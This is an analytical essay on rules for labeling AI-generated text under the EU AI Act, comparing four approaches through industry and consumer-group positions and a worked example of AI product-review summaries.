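### Four possible rules

Labeling everything AI generates is the simplest rule. A company would not have to judge how important a text is or what readers assume about it, and a regulator would only have to establish that AI wrote it. If every company complied, readers could also conclude that a person had written any text without a label.

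Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, came close to this position in June 2026 when she said that Europeans have a "right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*, 2026). But the law she was promoting requires no visible label on most AI text. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the consumer organization BEUC, opposed any delay to the labeling of generative AI but did not ask for a notice on every suggestion. The public may want broader labeling. *Australians demand AI labelling as trust concerns grow* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company YouGov and the media monitoring company Meltwater, in which 86% of Australians said brands should clearly label AI-generated material.

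A rule based on consequences and audience would label only texts in which an unnoticed error could do real harm, or whose readers are unlikely to recognize AI. People have limited attention, and a wrong drug dose deserves more of it than a wrong rucksack color. The Australian Government's *Be clear about AI-generated content* advises that disclosure may not always be necessary, depending on the content's potential impact and how much AI contributed. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) wanted periodic reminders only in high-risk cases. The software trade association BSA (2026) asked to exempt some professional uses, where the audience knows more.

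The trade bodies object to making these judgments case by case. The German Chamber complained that the case-by-case logic of the editorial exception puts an "unsustainable administrative burden" on small companies. The *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), from BSA and three other technology associations, asked the Commission to delete a reference to "case-by-case assessment" from its guidance on creative works. A fixed list of sensitive subjects would be easier to apply, but it would miss risks in ordinary subjects, such as a rucksack strap that breaks on a mountain.

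Retailers and broadcasters mostly want disclosure only where people would otherwise be misled. Such a rule would target the harm, which is a false belief, and leave other AI output unlabeled. EuroCommerce's *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), a letter from the retailers' association, gives the example of a sofa shown in an AI-generated living room. The shopper is buying the sofa, so it hardly matters that the room does not exist. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and seven other media associations made a similar request in their *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026). Barata Mir wants the Code of Practice to cover only systems that pose real risks of impersonation or deception, according to CCIA Europe's *AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025).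 The two letters are mainly about deep fakes, so applying their argument to text goes beyond what the associations wrote.

Someone has to find out what people believe, which is difficult. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, told the Commission that a bank's automated phone system was obviously artificial, even without a notice from the bank, because callers know such systems well. The group also thought the AI was obvious in the five chatbots it listed, but largely because of their names or the companies' own notices, so it might have judged them differently without these.

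Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue for dropping the visible origin label because it provides no information about truthfulness. They propose instead explaining how people produced a text and teaching readers to evaluate information. On the example screen, a similar approach would show where a summary's claims came from, how likely they are to be wrong and whether anyone paid to influence them. Readers could use all of these details. One participant in Google's study of the sparkle icon, for instance, cared only whether the information was right.

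More people support adding such information than replacing the label with it. In *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines*, Lemke and Böswald agree that a label does not show whether content is accurate, but they consider disclosure necessary, if not sufficient. Gallegos and colleagues suggest cues about reliability in addition to labels. Replacing the label would also be harder for companies. Software can print "AI-generated" automatically, but a company has to run tests before it can state an error rate, and it has an incentive to choose tests that make its product look good.

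The Commission's final guidelines gave industry only part of what it wanted. The *Joint Industry Statement* had asked that neither translations nor summaries automatically require a machine-readable mark, but the Commission exempted only translations. It also kept a broad definition of deep fakes, which covers realistic people and places that do not exist and requires no intention to deceive.

### A right to know

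People may have a right to know that AI was used even if labels barely change their opinions, as some experiments have found. A patient may reasonably want to know that a trainee performed her operation, even if it went well and she would have agreed to it anyway. The European Commission lists personal autonomy and human dignity among the values that Article 50 helps to uphold, and refers to a "right to be informed" when it explains why the exception for obvious AI should be narrow. On this view, a label succeeds if people learn from it that AI was used, even if they then act no differently.

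One objection to labeling is that readers have no general right to know how a text was produced. Nobody expects a shop to name the employee who wrote a product description or to disclose that she used a spellchecker. One participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) thought disclosure unnecessary because it "doesn't matter to the reader" whether AI contributed. But that participant was explaining why they need not disclose their own use of AI, and readers may prefer to decide for themselves what matters to them. The Australian survey suggests that many do care, although it is easy to say yes to a label in a survey, and people who want brands to label their content may not want six notices on one phone screen.

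Readers' right to disclosure seems strongest when they believe a person is addressing them, as in an email from a friend or a doctor, and weakest for a search completion. Labeling every element would not help the recipient of a friend's email, because only the sender sees the label beside a suggested reply.

A right to know can also be met without a permanent notice. A phone could let anyone tap a paragraph to see who or what wrote it, which would satisfy curious readers without bothering the rest. The *Joint Industry Statement* asked the Commission to accept layered designs of this kind, such as icons and contextual menus. But these designs work only for people who already wonder about the origin, since someone who assumes that customers wrote the summary has no reason to tap it.

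### Tracing mistakes and contesting them

BEUC argues that without labels consumers cannot properly judge whether online information is reliable, ask for explanations of AI-based decisions or complain to the authorities. It made this argument in February 2026 about the Digital Omnibus rather than in the consultations on Article 50. Asking for an explanation matters most when AI has decided something about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. The point about complaints is more relevant to the example screen.

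If a review summary says that a rucksack's straps tear, the manufacturer's response depends on whether a customer or software wrote that sentence. A customer may be accurately describing one bag, but software may have turned three complaints into a claim about every bag. If the manufacturer knows that software wrote the sentence, it can ask the shop to check the summary against the reviews and correct it.

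The words "AI-generated" do not show whom to contact, however. A "Report a mistake" button would be more useful, and it would also work for human errors. Machine-readable marks add little here because, according to the Commission, the marking duty concerns how content was created rather than who created it, and companies should not process information about the creator for that purpose.

Still, a report button helps only if people recognize a mistake as something they can report. A shopper who thinks a customer wrote "the straps tear" may treat it as an opinion, even after finding that hardly any reviews agree. A label saying that AI wrote the summary makes it clearer that the summary itself could be wrong.

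### Too many labels

Most of the industry respondents warn that unimportant labels will make people overlook important ones. "If warning messages become ubiquitous, people will stop noticing them," said Sophia Wistehube, a lawyer at the European Broadcasting Union, in the union's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026). Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, said that labels would "lose all meaning" if companies had to label everything from spell-checked emails to filtered photos. In their joint letter, the broadcasters add that labels on harmless material could make trustworthy media look unreliable.

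Research on habituation supports the general point. If a company labeled everything on the example screen, the notice above an answer about a drug dose would look the same as the one beside a reason for recommending hiking boots. The German Chamber also points out that push notifications and small pictures in phone apps leave little room for any label.

These organizations represent companies that would have to add the labels, and some of their examples exaggerate the burden. Article 50(2) exempts standard editing, so no provider has to mark a spell-checked email. The German Chamber's warning that "if everything requires marking, no one will pay attention to the markers" is about machine-readable marks. Readers normally can't see these, and could tire of them only if platforms turned them into visible labels.

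Supporters of labeling everything can also answer that notices do not all have to look alike. Food packaging in the EU lists every ingredient in small print but emphasizes the allergens. A phone could similarly use a small gray line to disclose AI origin and a red one to warn of a known risk. That might preserve the warning's effect, but the gray line would mainly serve the few people who look for it.

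### Origin and reliability as AI improves

An origin label is a useful warning only while AI text is more likely to be wrong than the text around it. Suppose half the sentences on a page are written by AI and half by people, and that 11% of the AI's sentences and 5% of the people's are wrong. A sentence chosen at random has an 8% chance of being wrong, and learning that AI wrote it raises that to 11%. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the average falls to 3.5%, and readers who still treat the label as a warning will check the sentences that are less likely to be wrong.

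Lemke and Böswald also point out that harmless content receives the same label as a misleading deep fake. The label can also lower confidence in correct text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* attributes this to "algorithm aversion", a general distrust of machines' work. As AI text becomes more accurate, more of that distrust will be misplaced.

Origin still matters when the error rate is lower, because software and people make different kinds of mistakes. A careless employee might misreport the reviews of one charger, while a faulty summarizer can make the same mistake on thousands of product pages. Readers who know about such faults can look for them if a label shows where AI was used. The right to know also remains, since it never depended on AI being unreliable. People who defend labels only as warnings, however, will have a weaker case each time the software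 improves.

### Mixed human and AI text

An "AI-generated" label divides text into two classes, but many texts fit neither. A shop employee might correct one word of an AI-written summary, rewrite half of it, or write all of it from an AI-produced outline. Germani and Spitale call the label a misleading binary. The technology associations asked the Commission to clarify when AI-modified content needs a mark.

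Under the Commission's guidelines, a mixture of human and AI writing can count as synthetic. But an AI-written article doesn't need a label if an editor properly reviews it and takes responsibility for it, even if the editor changes nothing. Two identical articles can therefore be labeled differently, and a reader who assumes the label describes the text would be wrong about at least one of them.

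A rule with a vague boundary can still be useful if most cases are far from that boundary, as they are on the example screen. No person edits a notification summary or a generated search answer before it appears, so nobody has to decide how much human work is enough. Suggested replies are harder to judge because the sender may change anything from a comma to the whole message, and news articles are even harder.

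More precise wording would help with some difficult cases. Lemke and Böswald suggest "altered by AI" as one option. A company could also say what the software did, such as "AI shortened this article", which remains true even if an editor later corrects the result.

The boundary between AI and human writing causes the most trouble under a rule that labels everything, because even small uses of AI then count. It matters less if companies disclose AI only where silence would mislead, since readers who have no particular belief about who wrote a text aren't misled when a person and an AI both did. If a shop employee lightly edited an AI-written text, her edit would matter only if the shop implied that she had written all of it.

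### The cost of honest disclosure

Because disclosing AI use often lowers trust, a company that labels its text may lose customers to one that does not. In Daily Guardian's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*, whose figures appear to come from the same YouGov survey, 32% of people across all markets said their trust in a brand would fall if they learned that AI had made its content, and 15% said it would rise. The German Chamber describes a customer who reads that AI altered a picture in an advertisement. The customer cannot tell whether AI changed the product or only the background, and may be put off in either case.

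By contrast, the Australian Government tells businesses that people are more likely to engage with them if they are transparent. The survey also gives this some support, since 59% said that failing to disclose AI use would damage their trust. People apparently dislike both the use of AI and its concealment, so a company benefits most from using AI without anyone finding out.

A compulsory label reduces the advantage of hiding AI use, because every shop that summarizes reviews with AI has to say so. This favors a rule that leaves companies little discretion, since the less honest ones would call their summaries unimportant to avoid labeling them. A shop that uses AI could still lose customers to a rival that pays people to write its summaries, but customers who prefer human work have a fair claim to know where to find it.

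One reply to the companies is that if customers trust a summary less once they know AI wrote it, they care about its origin, and a company that doesn't disclose it profits from their ignorance. This argument is persuasive when customers have paid for someone's personal attention. It is weaker when readers mark down an accurate text merely because of its label, since the company that omits the label is then avoiding a prejudice rather than hiding a defect.

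### One review summary under four rules

The product review summary shows how the rules differ. Suppose a shop's software summarizes 800 reviews of a rucksack and 800 of a phone charger. The rucksack's reviews contain nothing alarming, but 12 customers report that the charger overheats, and its summary mentions this. The shop can head either summary "Customers say" or, more neutrally, "Review highlights".

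| Rule | Rucksack, "Review highlights" | Rucksack, "Customers say" | Charger, "Review highlights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every AI-generated element | AI label | AI label | AI label |
| Label by consequences and audience | No label | No label | Prominent AI label |
| Disclose only where silence would mislead | Probably no label | AI label, if shoppers think customers wrote it and this matters to them | Probably no label |
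| Replace origin labels | Number of reviews behind each claim | Number of reviews behind each claim | "12 of 800 reviews report overheating" |

The heading of a review summary matters only if the test for labeling is whether shoppers would be misled without a label. A summary headed "Customers say" suggests that customers wrote it, while few shoppers would have a firm belief about who wrote one headed "Review highlights". EuroCommerce does not mention review summaries, but its test of a genuine risk of misleading users would probably lead to the same distinction.

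The product matters most under the rule based on consequences. The shop would have to recognize the charger as a safety risk before deciding on a label, and the best evidence of that risk is in the reviews its software has just condensed. If the summary omitted the complaints about overheating, the shop might classify the charger as harmless and leave out the label where shoppers needed it most.

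If the manufacturer had paid the shop to play down the overheating, even a prominent origin label would not reveal the payment. The payment would come to light if the shop had to correct misleading omissions or disclose its commercial interests, but neither disclosure would make the biased summary acceptable.

If a shop labeled everything on a product page that involved AI, it would also have to label customer reviews, since some customers will have used AI to write or polish them. The shop usually cannot tell which reviews these are. But if it labeled only its own summary, shoppers might assume that people wrote everything below it without AI.

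The counts require the most work because the software has to match each claim to the right reviews. It can miscount, for example by treating "gets warm" as a report of overheating. A shopper also couldn't learn from "12 of 800 reviews" whether AI wrote the paragraph.

Amazon's existing line, "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews", would satisfy someone who wants every element labeled, and it corrects the impression that "Customers say" creates. Someone who wants labeling to depend on consequences would print that line larger for the charger. Someone who wants to replace origin labels would delete "AI-generated", keep the part about customer reviews and add the number of complaints.
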